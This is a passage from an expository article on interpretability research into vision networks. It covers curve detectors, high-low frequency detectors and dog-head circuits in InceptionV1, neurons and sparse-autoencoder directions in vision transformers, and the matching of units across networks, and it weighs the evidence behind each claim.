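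The black-and-white detectors in mixed3a work by inhibition. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour units, so any colour suppresses them. For example, a unit with a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from each of two colour units has an activation of 1 when both are inactive and 0 when either has an activation of 1. When the unit is active, attribution would find no contribution from any input, so an inspector has to read the weights to see what it does. Such a unit may be useful for ImageNet because whether a photograph is in greyscale can be a clue to its class.

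Triangle detectors in InceptionV1 are named for what activates them, which doesn't fit their use as well. The weights build them from line detectors in a sensible way, but later units seem to use them mostly to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to find the outlines of convex objects.

The boundary detectors in mixed3b look like edge or curve detectors at first, but their weights show that they combine several cues, including changes in colour and the texture changes picked up by high-low frequency detectors. They respond similarly whatever the direction of the change. The oriented fur detectors combine simpler fur units from mixed3a, arranged so that the directions of the fur converge. Olah's team thinks this family may be specific to ImageNet, which contains many pictures of dogs.

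The team presented the families as working categories. It suspects that some are real, but it grouped many others for convenience or has little confidence in them. Many units received only a few minutes of scrutiny. The layer mixed3b was especially frustrating, because some of its units seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still respond to much else, and have no good description at either level. The team compares its work to Mendeleev arranging the chemical elements before anyone had a theory to explain the arrangement. That is a fair defence of sorting units early, but each unit's assignment to a family is still one team's judgement, and most of these judgements have not had the tests that the curve family has had.

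The five layers contain only a minority of InceptionV1's units, and those units are not a typical sample. Olah's team started there partly because the layers are close to the pixels and their circuits are short. Success with these layers is weaker evidence about the deeper ones, which contain the units that detect dog heads.

### Dog heads facing left and right

A classifier with 120 dog breeds among its classes needs to recognize a dog's head whichever way the snout points. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 does this with a mechanism spread over four layers. A simpler solution would be a unit that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

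For three layers, the network has two parallel sets of units, one for parts of heads facing left and one for the same parts facing right. Each set has negative weights to the other, so strong evidence for one direction suppresses the other. In the last step, units with positive weights from both sets respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". Complex Gabors also follow it, with dark-to-light and light-to-dark edges as the two cases.

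The mutual inhibition has a consequence that simple numbers make clear. Let *l* be the evidence for a left-facing head at some position and *r* the evidence for a right-facing one, each either 0 or 1:

$$\text{left} = \max(0,\; l - r), \qquad \text{right} = \max(0,\; r - l), \qquad \text{head} = \text{left} + \text{right}$$

If only *l* or only *r* is 1, the head unit's activation is 1. If both are 1, each side cancels the other and the activation is 0. Logicians call this an exclusive or. The real circuit only approximates it, because its activations are graded and the inhibition may not cancel exactly. Still, a jumble of parts pointing both ways should excite the later units less than a proper head.

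The weights also depend on position. The region that excites the later units extends from the centre in a different direction for a left-facing head than for a right-facing one, so the snout ends up at about the same point in both cases.

The circuit is evidence in the dispute over texture, because a network that relied on fur alone would have no use for separate left and right pathways. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced them. But most of the evidence for the circuit comes from the weights between units they had already named, so it depends on whether those names are correct. More direct routes also run from the parts to the later head detectors, bypassing the two pathways. The earlier ablation, after which the network misclassified animals that face right, supports the account of one of the pathways. A stricter test would be to edit the weights between the pathways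 and predict what changes. Olah and colleagues said they intended to do this in a later article.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which every layer updates in two steps. The attention step moves information between patches, and the feed-forward step processes each patch separately. Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways for these networks. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses it for an output of the first half of the feed-forward step. Such a neuron is similar to a channel, because the same weights apply to every patch. The paper describes the organization of these neurons as relatively unexplored, although researchers had catalogued InceptionV1's early layers long before.

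Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted feature visualization to a wide range of transformers. The transformers, like convolutional networks, had units that responded to backgrounds. In transformers trained with language, such as CLIP's, the units responded more to concepts than to visual patterns.

Some transformer units have a clear function that a collection of top photographs would not reveal. A few patches in each image acquire far larger values than the rest. In DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, these outliers make up about 2% of patches and tend to lie in plain background, according to *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026). A common explanation is that the network uses them as spare storage for information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025)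 measured the size of the patch values after every step for 1,000 ImageNet images. The outliers appeared after a feed-forward step, and fewer than ten neurons seemed to drive them. These neurons were active at all the outlier positions and at few others, and the researchers could move the outliers elsewhere in the image by changing the neurons' activations.

This is good causal evidence about what the neurons do. But it's doubtful that they are interpretable in the sense used so far, which requires a unit to respond to a nameable property of the image. Someone who inspected only the top crops would see mostly empty background and might well label the neurons background detectors.

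Other work on transformers has largely moved from single units to directions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, a 2025 study of three transformers, trained sparse autoencoders on the running lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set. The researchers and 16 volunteers from outside the field then rated directions and raw neurons without knowing which was which, giving 1 if a sample was interpretable, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if not. Both groups rated the directions well above the neurons in every layer. The comparison may understate how interpretable units can be, because the neurons appear to have been single entries in the running lists rather than outputs inside the feed-forward step, where a single unit is more likely to have a meaning of its own.

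The researchers named about 6,600 directions by hand, 200 per layer. Many match families in InceptionV1, including edges, textures and curves, and as in InceptionV1, later layers have more directions for object parts and objects. One direction responds to the foreheads of various animals. Others reflect the transformer's design. An early direction for L-shaped corners responds only when the corner fits inside one patch. Other directions respond to particular rows, columns or places in the image. The transformer receives each patch's position as input, whereas a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere.

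One of the late directions was for graffiti, and it contributed to the answer "freight car" because many of ImageNet's freight cars have graffiti on them. The researchers switched off directions of this kind for seven classes, then compared the scores of photographs of the real object with those of photographs showing only the misleading cue. The photographs of the real object scored higher about 90% of the time, up from 85%, while overall ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

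## How strong is the evidence that some units detect curves?

Most of the units described so far got their names after a short inspection, but Olah's team studied a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b for months. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, calls curve detectors probably the best-characterized units in the network. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels at its own preferred angle, and slightly prefers different colours on the two sides of the curve. The team excludes units for circles, spirals and S-shapes, which use curves as parts.

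The team chose curves because they are a middle case in the dispute over whether units detect meaningful features. Almost everyone accepts that the first layer detects edges, but many researchers doubt that later units detect heads or cars. Curves are easy to draw to specification, and the units are close enough to the pixels for an inspector to trace every connection back to the image. Still, detecting curves in ordinary photographs is hard, and classical computer vision has arguably never solved the problem.

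When the team calls the ten units "curve detectors", it means that curves themselves activate each unit, rather than something that tends to accompany curves. It also means that each unit responds to curves with a wide range of radii, colours and textures, that none has a meaningful second function, and that together the ten cover every orientation.

### The seven arguments

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for these claims in *Zoom In*. They recommend the set as a general toolkit, and none of the arguments is specific to curves.

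| Argument | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Evidence that curves cause the activation |
| Dataset examples | The unit's behaviour on real photographs, including any second kind of image it responds to |
| Synthetic examples | The separate effects of angle, radius and colour |
| Joint tuning | A check that the ten units detect rotated versions of the same thing |
| How the unit is built | A mechanism in the weights, and a chance to spot a second cause of activation |
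| How the unit is used | A check that later units treat its output as a curve |
| Hand-written circuit | A test of whether the explanation is complete enough to rebuild the unit |

The first four of the seven lines of evidence treat the unit as a black box. The last three depend on the weights, and therefore on the names given to neighbouring units, so they are not fully independent of one another. Olah and colleagues conclude that curves do cause these units to respond, that each unit prefers a different angle, and that any other stimulus must be rare or have a weaker effect, though they don't claim to have ruled out a rare one.

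### Photographs that activate 3b:379

Feature visualization produced a curve every time, even with a diversity term that pushes the generated images to differ from one another. This makes it unlikely that another pattern activates the units about as strongly as curves do. The method could still miss a pattern that activates them more weakly.

To look at weaker responses, the team concentrated on one unit, 3b:379, since some of the work had to be done by hand. Its average pre-activation is about −200, and it is active in only 11% of cases. Above zero, the frequency of an activation falls off exponentially with its size. A random sample of images from the whole range showed a clear progression:

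| Pre-activation | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimized image |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly off the preferred angle or otherwise defective |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

A curve detector should produce this order. But many of the images that activate the unit most strongly show clocks, and one can't tell from a crop containing a clock whether the unit responds to the rim or to clocks. The team therefore used attribution to draw the parts of each photograph that contributed to the unit's response, and the drawings showed curves.

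Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, then labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. He drew the same number from each activation bin, with bins 100 wide, and sorted the images into four groups:

- **Curve**: an arc at about the right angle that crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve**: a similar arc with a significant defect, such as a corner in the middle.
- **Opposing curve**: an arc more than 45 degrees off.
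- **Unrelated**: no curve.

The groups separated well by activation, with curves at the top of the range and opposing curves at the bottom. However, the "unrelated" group included many images that activated the unit. The team looked at the attribution drawings for these images and found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because, after looking at hundreds of arcs, he began to see afterimages and couldn't tell real curves from illusions. The team suggests that 3b:379 detects curves better than a person does in these cases.

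That may be right, but the attribution drawings are weak evidence for it. They show what would excite the contributing units in mixed3a, and some of those units are themselves early curve detectors. If noise in a photograph set off one of these detectors by mistake, the drawing would still contain a curve. All the labels come from one person who already had a view about what the unit does. Having a second person label the same images, or the same person relabel them after a rest, would have been a better check than the drawings.

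### How much of the unit's output comes from curves?

A strong activation of 3b:379 almost always means a curve, but strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on an ordinary plot of the unit's activity. Someone could fairly object that the unit's typical behaviour is to be weakly active for no clear reason. The team answered by weighting each bin by its activation and frequency, the measure from the dog-head example, which it calls contribution to expected value. For a given label, the share is

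$$\text{share}(\text{label}) = \frac{\sum_k a_k\, P(\text{bin } k)\, P(\text{label} \mid \text{bin } k)}{\sum_k a_k\, P(\text{bin } k)}$$

where a_k is the activation in bin k. The denominator is the unit's average activation, which statisticians call its expected value, and the numerator is the part of that average that comes from images with the label.

The effect of the weighting can be calculated from the exponential fall-off. Under an exponential distribution, about 5% of the cases in which the unit is active exceed three times the average positive activation. Since the unit is active 11% of the time, these are roughly one in 180 of all cases, but they supply about 20% of the unit's total output.

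By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team considers the measure conservative, since strong activations may matter even more than their size implies. For example, a pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each block. The other 45% comes from images that Cammarata put in the remaining groups. According to the team, these are labelling errors or noisy images that falsely activate the unit. Labelling errors would mean that the unit is more selective for curves than 55% suggests, while false activations would mean that later layers receive a good deal of noise. The data don't show how much of the 45% comes from each.

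The figure also doesn't show how many curves the unit misses. Detectors usually come with a precision-recall curve, which shows how many false alarms one must accept to catch a given share of the targets. The team decided not to include one. If the labels are correct, most curves in ImageNet fall in the bins where 3b:379 is weakly active or inactive, because those bins hold so many more images. But as with the made-up dog heads, a few labelling mistakes in such large bins could produce this result on their own. The team thinks that labelling error and the rarity of clear curves explain at least part of it. Leaving out the plot was sensible, but it means the study doesn't show what fraction of the curves in photographs the unit detects.

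### Drawn curves, edges and angles

Drawn stimuli avoid the labelling problem because the person who draws a curve knows its angle and radius. The team varied both and recorded the activation for each combination. The best of these simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and they had about the same angle and curvature as the optimized image. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference.

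Tight curves activated the unit over a wider range of angles than gentle ones because a tight arc spans more directions than a gentle arc of the same length, so it is more likely to include some that the unit responds to. An arc turns through an angle, in radians, equal to its length divided by its radius. A 60-pixel arc turns through 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 14 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels.

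However, changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team calls the curve detectors fragile and reports the same problem in other families, as early as the Gabor filters in conv2d1. A curve detector therefore generally responds to curves near its preferred angle, but this tendency doesn't reliably predict its response to a particular curve. The team varied only two properties, and expects that an adversary who could change every pixel would find worse swings.

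The units also respond partly to things that aren't curves. Straight edges activate them somewhat within a narrow range of angles. A straight edge can be called a curve of infinite radius, but that stretches the meaning of "curve". To test whether any shape at the right angle would activate the units, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. A corner activated a unit somewhat whenever either line lay along the unit's preferred curve, and most when both lines fitted the curve as closely as they could. The team then rounded the corner in steps, and each rounder version activated the unit more strongly than the one before.

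These tests support the name "curve detector", because the unit responds more strongly as the shape becomes more like a curve. They also show that there is no sharp cutoff between its responses to curves and to other shapes. How much the weak responses count against the name depends on whether they come from the same mechanism as the strong ones, and examining the weights can help determine that.

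### Ten units and their angles

In 2019, the neuroscientist Brian Wandell had pressed the team on its failure to use tuning curves and on the importance of families of units. In the joint tuning test, the team rotated photographs that strongly activate one curve unit. As the image turned, that unit's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve while the activation of the unit with the next preferred angle rose. Only the photograph's rotation changed, and ten unrelated detectors that respond to curved objects wouldn't activate in sequence like this, so the test is good evidence that the ten units detect the same thing at different angles.

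However, when the team plotted the responses of all ten units around a circle, there were two large gaps in coverage at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other units in the layer, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill these gaps, and Gorton later found more curve detectors in the gaps by looking at combinations of units. The layer as a whole therefore comes closer to covering every orientation than the ten units do.

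### How the weights build a large curve

The curve units in mixed3b get most of their input from mixed3a units that detect lines and smaller curves. Olah and colleagues found that in the 5×5 grid of weights between an early curve unit and a mixed3b unit with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. A large curve excites the mixed3b unit because at each point along it, a small curve (which they call a tangent curve) touches it and bends the same way. Early units for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points.

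A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. Here are the weights from an early unit for small arches to a later unit for large ones:

```
 0  0  0  0  0
 0  1  1  1  0
 1  0  0  0  1
 0  0  0  0  0
 0  0  0  0  0
```

A second early unit, for small upside-down arches, has the same weights with a minus sign. A large arch gives the first early unit an activation of 1 at all five marked positions and leaves the second at 0, so the total is 5. If the left part of the arch is missing, only three positions contribute and the total is 3. A straight horizontal line along the second row passes through three marked positions. Since it bends neither way, it activates both early units slightly, say 0.3 each at every one of those positions, and the total is 3×0.3 − 3×0.3 = 0.

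Real weights don't cancel this exactly, and the later unit also receives input from line detectors, so a straight edge in the right place, or a corner with one arm along the curve, will have some effect. The team therefore regards the weak responses to edges and angles as part of the curve mechanism and not as a second function. The weights make that a reasonable reading. If corners had activated the unit through a separate group of corner detectors, a second function would have been the better description.

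In the real grids, when the early unit's angle differs slightly from the later unit's, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the curve where the early unit's angle fits better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred angle from one curve unit to the next. Because of this symmetry, someone who understands the connections of one curve unit largely understands those of the other nine.

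Curve units also become more selective in later layers. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. These weak responses, which the team calls echoes, are gone by mixed3b, which fits the negative weights from units that detect opposing curves.

The account above covers only the largest of each curve unit's weights. After expansion, each unit has 25 weights from each of the 256 units in mixed3a, or 6,400 in all. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation, but they say they don't know what many of the smaller weights do. Their reading of the weights also leaves out the ReLU inside the module, so it could miss effects like those Voss and colleagues found in 3b:345.

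The curve units feed later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which use them in the arrangement one would expect. If a circle detector had used them in a random pattern, that would have suggested they were mislabeled. This evidence covers only the next steps in the network and doesn't show how much InceptionV1's final outputs depend on the curve units.

### A replacement written by hand

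For the last argument, the team tried to build curve detectors without training. Olah describes the result as a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rewriting a program from an understanding of what it does, without copying the code. A small Python program set around 50,000 weights for several hundred units across five layers. The layers build up curves in the same order the team found in InceptionV1. Gabor filters combine into rudimentary lines, these into proper lines and early curves, and these into full curves.

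*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written detectors with the network's own on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and angles. This is a harder test than explaining a unit after the fact, because an explanation in words can leave out a step that a working program needs. If the team had misunderstood how lines combine into curves, the hand-written detectors would probably have had visibly different tuning.

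The artificial network handles variations in colour and texture less well than InceptionV1. The team had described tolerance of such variations as a central property of curve detectors, so the replacement lacks some part of how the natural units achieve it. The missing part may lie among the small weights that nobody has explained. Matching tuning also shows only that the described method is sufficient for the behaviour the comparison measured, since two networks that respond alike to clean drawn curves could still respond differently to photographs.

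### Perpendicular lines

The optimized images for the curve units have short lines sticking out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and such lines slightly increase the activation. The team calls this combing, and it still has no agreed explanation. It also occurs in line detectors and in curve detectors from other networks, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of these ten units.

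The team considered several explanations:

- Many curves in photographs come with perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face.
- The curve units may double as fur detectors in some contexts.
- Perpendicular lines may increase the contrast between the direction of the curve and the directions around it.
- Combing may be a by-product of how earlier layers check that they have found a single strong line and not a repeating texture.

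If combing helps the network detect fur, rather than being just a by-product of the circuit, it contradicts the claim that the curve units have no second function, even if that function is small. Combing also put unwanted perpendicular lines in the tracings made by a prototype the team built to trace curves in photographs using these units. The team thinks that editing the circuit could remove the lines, but doubts in any case that the prototype would beat classical software designed for the job.

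### Ten detectors or one?

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, looked at the curve units again in *Structuring Sparsity*. They accept that InceptionV1 detects curves but question whether ten separate detectors are the right description. They trained a second network to break InceptionV1's activations into blocks, each a group of directions that can represent a whole range of related patterns. A single block was active for drawn curves at every angle.

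Fel and colleagues then broke down the block's response into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A few such waves are enough to produce a unit with a narrow preference. An equal mixture of three,

$$r(\theta) = \cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$$

where θ is the distance from the preferred angle, equals 3 at the preferred angle, 0 at 45 degrees away and −1 for a curve facing the opposite way. After a ReLU, almost nothing remains except one bump around the preferred angle, much like the tuning of 3b:379. A unit that draws mainly on the second wave would respond equally to curves facing opposite ways, and Fel and colleagues think this explains some curve-detecting units whose response repeats every 180 degrees.

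On this view, each of the ten curve units partly measures one continuous quantity, the orientation of a curve. This strengthens the case that the network represents curves, because another method found the same property, but it weakens the idea that each unit is a natural part with its own function. It also makes the gaps between the ten preferred angles less puzzling, since the layer can contain information about the angles in between without having units devoted to them.

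### The cost

The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Studying InceptionV1's 10,000 units at ten a month would take more than 80 years. The team argues that few units need such detailed study. It understood the basics of the curve units at first glance from the optimized images and photographs, and the later work mostly confirmed and refined that impression.

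This is some reason to trust a quick look at other units, but the team had picked curves partly because they are simple, easy to draw and close to the pixels. One layer further on, it is already less clear what a unit detects. In tests with drawn curves, unit 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, with odd extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show cups and pans seen from above at a slant, and the team concluded that the unit is better described as detecting the tilted circle of a rim.

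## What are high-low frequency detectors, and do they occur beyond one network?

High-low frequency detectors are units that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine texture and the other side is smooth or coarse. The name refers to spatial frequency. Olah's team found fifteen of them in mixed3a, one layer before the curve detectors it also studied. The team chose curves partly because anyone might guess that a vision network detects them, but it had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors.

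Spatial frequency measures how often an image alternates between light and dark over a given distance. Stripes 2 pixels wide repeat every 4 pixels, so their frequency is 0.25 cycles per pixel. Stripes 20 pixels wide have a frequency of 0.025. Photographs mix many frequencies. Gravel or fur in sharp focus has many high ones, while a clear sky or a blurred background has mostly low ones.

An ordinary edge filter can miss the boundary between two such areas when they have the same average brightness. Suppose a checkerboard of single black and white pixels lies to the left of plain grey. The vertical-edge filter from the first section subtracts the sum of its right column from the sum of its left. The left column contains 1, 0, 1 at one position and 0, 1, 0 at the next one down, while the grey column always adds up to 1.5. The score therefore alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, compared with 3 for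 a black-and-white edge.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* presents the family as an answer to the worry that people inspecting a network may only be able to understand units that match an idea they already have. Curve detectors could not settle this because neuroscientists had already found similar cells in animals. The high-low units confused Olah and colleagues at first and seemed simple only in retrospect. The essay suggests they may be a small success for the hope that studying networks will teach people useful visual concepts.

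High-low frequency detectors show that inspection can turn up units researchers didn't expect, as well as confirm their guesses. But we can't infer from one surprising family how many other units with unfamiliar functions inspectors have missed. Once the team had named these units, it could also start seeing frequency changes too readily, so it had to test this label as it would any other.

### Testing the name

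The optimized images for these units have a busy pattern on one side and a smooth area on the other. When the team added the diversity term for 3a:136, all of the images kept this contrast. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but the team thinks they probably lie outside the region that affects the unit.

The ImageNet crops that most strongly activate 3a:136 have no object in common. They include the latticework of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. Many show a textured object in focus against a blurred background. Some show a change in frequency where there is no object boundary, so the team distinguishes these units from boundary detectors.

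The drawn images described earlier varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and the family covered the full 360 degrees. Covering every case takes a full circle because these units respond differently to fine texture on the left than to fine texture on the right.

The three tests agree but are less thorough than those for the curve unit 3b:379. The study includes no blind labelling across the activation range and no estimate of how much of a unit's output comes from frequency changes. The strongest further evidence comes from the weights.

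### Splitting the weights into two factors

The team considered two ways the units could get their orientation. They could combine inputs that are already oriented, as the curve units do with smaller curves, or they could arrange unoriented inputs in space. In the second case, every detector in the family should use the same inputs, and only the positions of those inputs should differ.

The weights from conv2d2 to 3a:110 suggest the second. Most of the large weights belong to units that excite 3a:110 on the left and inhibit it on the right, or the reverse. The other detectors have the same two groups of inputs in different positions. To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, the method described earlier for summarizing weights.

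The first step is to write the weights as a table with a row for each position in the filter and a column for each input unit. Here is a made-up table with three positions and four inputs, two of which respond to fine texture and two to smooth areas:

| Position | Fine 1 | Fine 2 | Smooth 1 | Smooth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | −2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

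The second step is to approximate the table with two groups of inputs. As in the earlier formula, each group has a list of memberships (H), one per input, and a list of effects (S), one per position. Here, the high-frequency group has memberships of (2, 1, 0, 0) and effects of (1, 0, −1) from left to right. The low-frequency group has memberships of (0, 0, 2, 1) and effects of (−1, 0, 1). Multiplying each group's effects by its memberships and adding the two results gives the table exactly.

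The team calls the factorization one-sided because only the memberships must be non-negative. The effects can have either sign, since a group may excite a detector in one place and inhibit it in another. Without the constraint, a single group with memberships of (2, 1, −2, −1) would reproduce the whole table. The constraint therefore helps separate the inputs into two groups that a person can inspect one at a time.

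In the third step, the team checked what the two groups detect. It optimized an image for each weighted combination of inputs and got a generic fine pattern for one and a generic smooth pattern for the other. It then drew single-frequency textures and rotated them, and found that each group's response depended mainly on the frequency and hardly at all on the angle. The team calls the groups the HF-factor and the LF-factor. Each factor combines several units, with the five largest memberships ranging from 0.93 to 0.55 in the HF-factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the LF-factor, so the interpretable parts here are directions in conv2d2.

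The last step is to look at where each factor excites and inhibits a detector. Simplified grids for two detectors might look like this:

```
                         HF-factor      LF-factor

 A: fine on the left      1  0 -1       -1  0  1
                          1  0 -1       -1  0  1
                          1  0 -1       -1  0  1

 B: fine at the top       1  1  1       -1 -1 -1
                          0  0  0        0  0  0
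                         -1 -1 -1        1  1  1
```

Suppose an image has fine texture in the left column and is smooth in the right column, and the HF-factor and LF-factor each have an activation of 1 where their pattern appears. Detector A gets 3 from each factor, for a total of 6. For the mirror image it gets −6, which the ReLU turns into 0, and for fine texture everywhere it gets 3 − 3 = 0. Detector B gets 0 from the first image because its positive and negative weights cancel. If the boundary runs diagonally, with fine texture at the three positions in the upper left corner and a smooth area at the three in the lower right, both detectors get 4. Rotating the grids therefore rotates the boundary angle that activates a detector most, although neither factor has an orientation.

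Detector A's HF grid is the same as the vertical-edge filter from the first section, but it multiplies the amount of fine texture at each position instead of the brightness. The team noticed that the real weights also resemble an edge filter, with a 1-2-1 pattern like that of the Sobel filter, which is standard in image processing.

The real grids are close to this scheme. Where one factor excites a detector, the other inhibits it by about the same amount. Unit 181 of conv2d2 seems to serve as one more detector of fine texture, even though it already responds to a contrast between textures and so has a spatial layout of its own. If 3a:70 used that layout, the weights between them should form a positive stripe along the boundary, but they follow the HF-factor's pattern instead. The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may explain why those colours appear on the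 textured side of the optimized images.

One reason for caution is that the factorization uses expanded weights, which the team calls a poor approximation of the network's behaviour, though a reasonable guide to what influences what. Another is that the narrow layer these weights skip compresses the inputs much as the factorization does, which may make the two factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. But the team found similar factors in networks without this layer.

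### What the next layer does with them

The team ranked the units of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries of some sort. Boundary detectors combine texture with other cues. For example, 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, also uses the ends of lines.

This unit responds to a change of texture in either direction because its weights from a detector for fine texture on the left are nearly the same as those from a detector for fine texture on the right. This suits a boundary detector, because an object may be more or less textured than its background. In 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, negative weights suppress the unit where a change of texture would break up a region that should be continuous.

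The other uses are more varied and include an hourglass detector (3b:365) and a unit for textures that differ between centre and surround (3b:276). "Boundary detection of some sort" is a loose category, and the team that named the high-low units also named the units in mixed3b. The weights make it plausible that InceptionV1 uses the high-low units to find boundaries, but the study doesn't report removing them to see whether boundary detection gets worse.

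### The same families in other networks

All of this could be a peculiarity of InceptionV1. The team therefore searched other ImageNet classifiers and found high-low frequency detectors at similar depths, where depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers:

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
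| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

These detectors are single units, not combinations chosen to imitate the ones in InceptionV1. Their preferred angles vary a little between networks, but each network's family covers the full circle. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places had candidate detectors for three directions. Factorizing the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 gave one factor for high frequencies and one for low in each network, with nearly symmetric effects.

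Curve detectors seem to be at least as common. Olah and colleagues reported finding them in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and gave examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence anecdotal in 2020 because they had not yet invested enough in comparing networks. They also pointed out that two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things, such as fur texture and a dog's body. They wanted researchers to characterize a feature in several networks and then show that the same weight structure produces it in each.

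The 2021 study of high-low frequency detectors comes close to that standard for one family. Two units could look alike by coincidence, but a whole family that covers the full circle of orientations and has the same two kinds of input is much harder to explain by chance. Still, the researchers knew what they were looking for and judged the matches by eye. All the networks in the table are convolutional and were trained on ImageNet, so the study doesn't show whether the detectors would appear in networks of a very different design.

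### Matching units without knowing what they detect

Researchers can also compare networks automatically. They run the same images through two networks and calculate how closely the activations of each pair of units rise and fall together. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{a_n - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{b_n - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

where a and b are the activations of the two units at N image positions, μ is a unit's average and σ its standard deviation. The result is 1 if the activations always move together in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Dividing by σ means that a unit with generally larger activations can still match one with smaller ones.

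Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained several networks and compared them in three ways. One method paired each unit with a single unit in the other network. Another predicted a unit from a few units in the other network, and the last matched groups with groups. The methods can give different answers about the same networks. Suppose one network has two curve units whose responses are cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the curve's angle, and another has a unit that responds most at 45 degrees. Its response is

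$$\cos(\theta - 45^\circ) = 0.71\cos\theta + 0.71\sin\theta$$

If all angles are equally common, this unit has a correlation of 0.71 with each unit in the first network, but a combination of those two units reproduces it exactly. Both networks contain the same information about angles but divide it differently among their units.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) concludes that almost no single neuron, or small set of neurons, learns the same representation in two networks. It searched for the smallest groups of neurons in one network that match a group in another to within a set tolerance, and found hardly any small groups that qualified. Layers near the output were similar as wholes, but the study attributes this to their having to produce the same answers.

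*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used a more lenient test and found shared units in a more varied set of networks. It compared three networks that generate images and five that analyse them, the latter trained with class labels, with captions or without labels. The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 images and passed these to the other networks. They kept a pair of units if each was among the other's five best matches, and linked the networks through the generator's units. For a typical set of networks and images, this yielded around 50 shared concepts, including heads, hands, shirts, object contours, shading and skin tones.

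The networks in that study differ far more in design and training than the classifiers in the table do, so shared training labels can't account for the matches. But 50 concepts is few for networks with thousands of units. Correlation also doesn't solve the problem of the fur and the dog's body. Two units in different networks seemed to detect tongues, but in one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, both were active where the tongue would normally be. The units did match, but the name "tongue" was wrong or at least incomplete.

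The discouraging 2018 result and the 50 shared concepts are compatible because they come from tests with different criteria. To pass the first test, a small group of neurons has to reproduce another network's activations closely. A pair of units with only a moderate correlation can pass the second if no more than a few other units match better. The best-correlated pair between any two networks therefore always passes, however low its correlation.

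For that reason, the control experiment in Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, is valuable. They applied a stricter version of the matching, in which each neuron had to be the other's single best match, to networks with random weights. It found very few pairs, and the number did not grow systematically with the size of the networks. In trained networks it did. The researchers matched vision transformers of about 80 million to 5 billion parameters with image generators of similar size, and the number of shared neurons R followed a power law in the number of neurons N:

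$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared neurons, so the shared fraction falls by 60%. A catalogue of shared units would therefore cover less of a larger network.

Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature of rank r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. Training, in their model, finds the values of s_r that maximize

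$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \leq \kappa N$$

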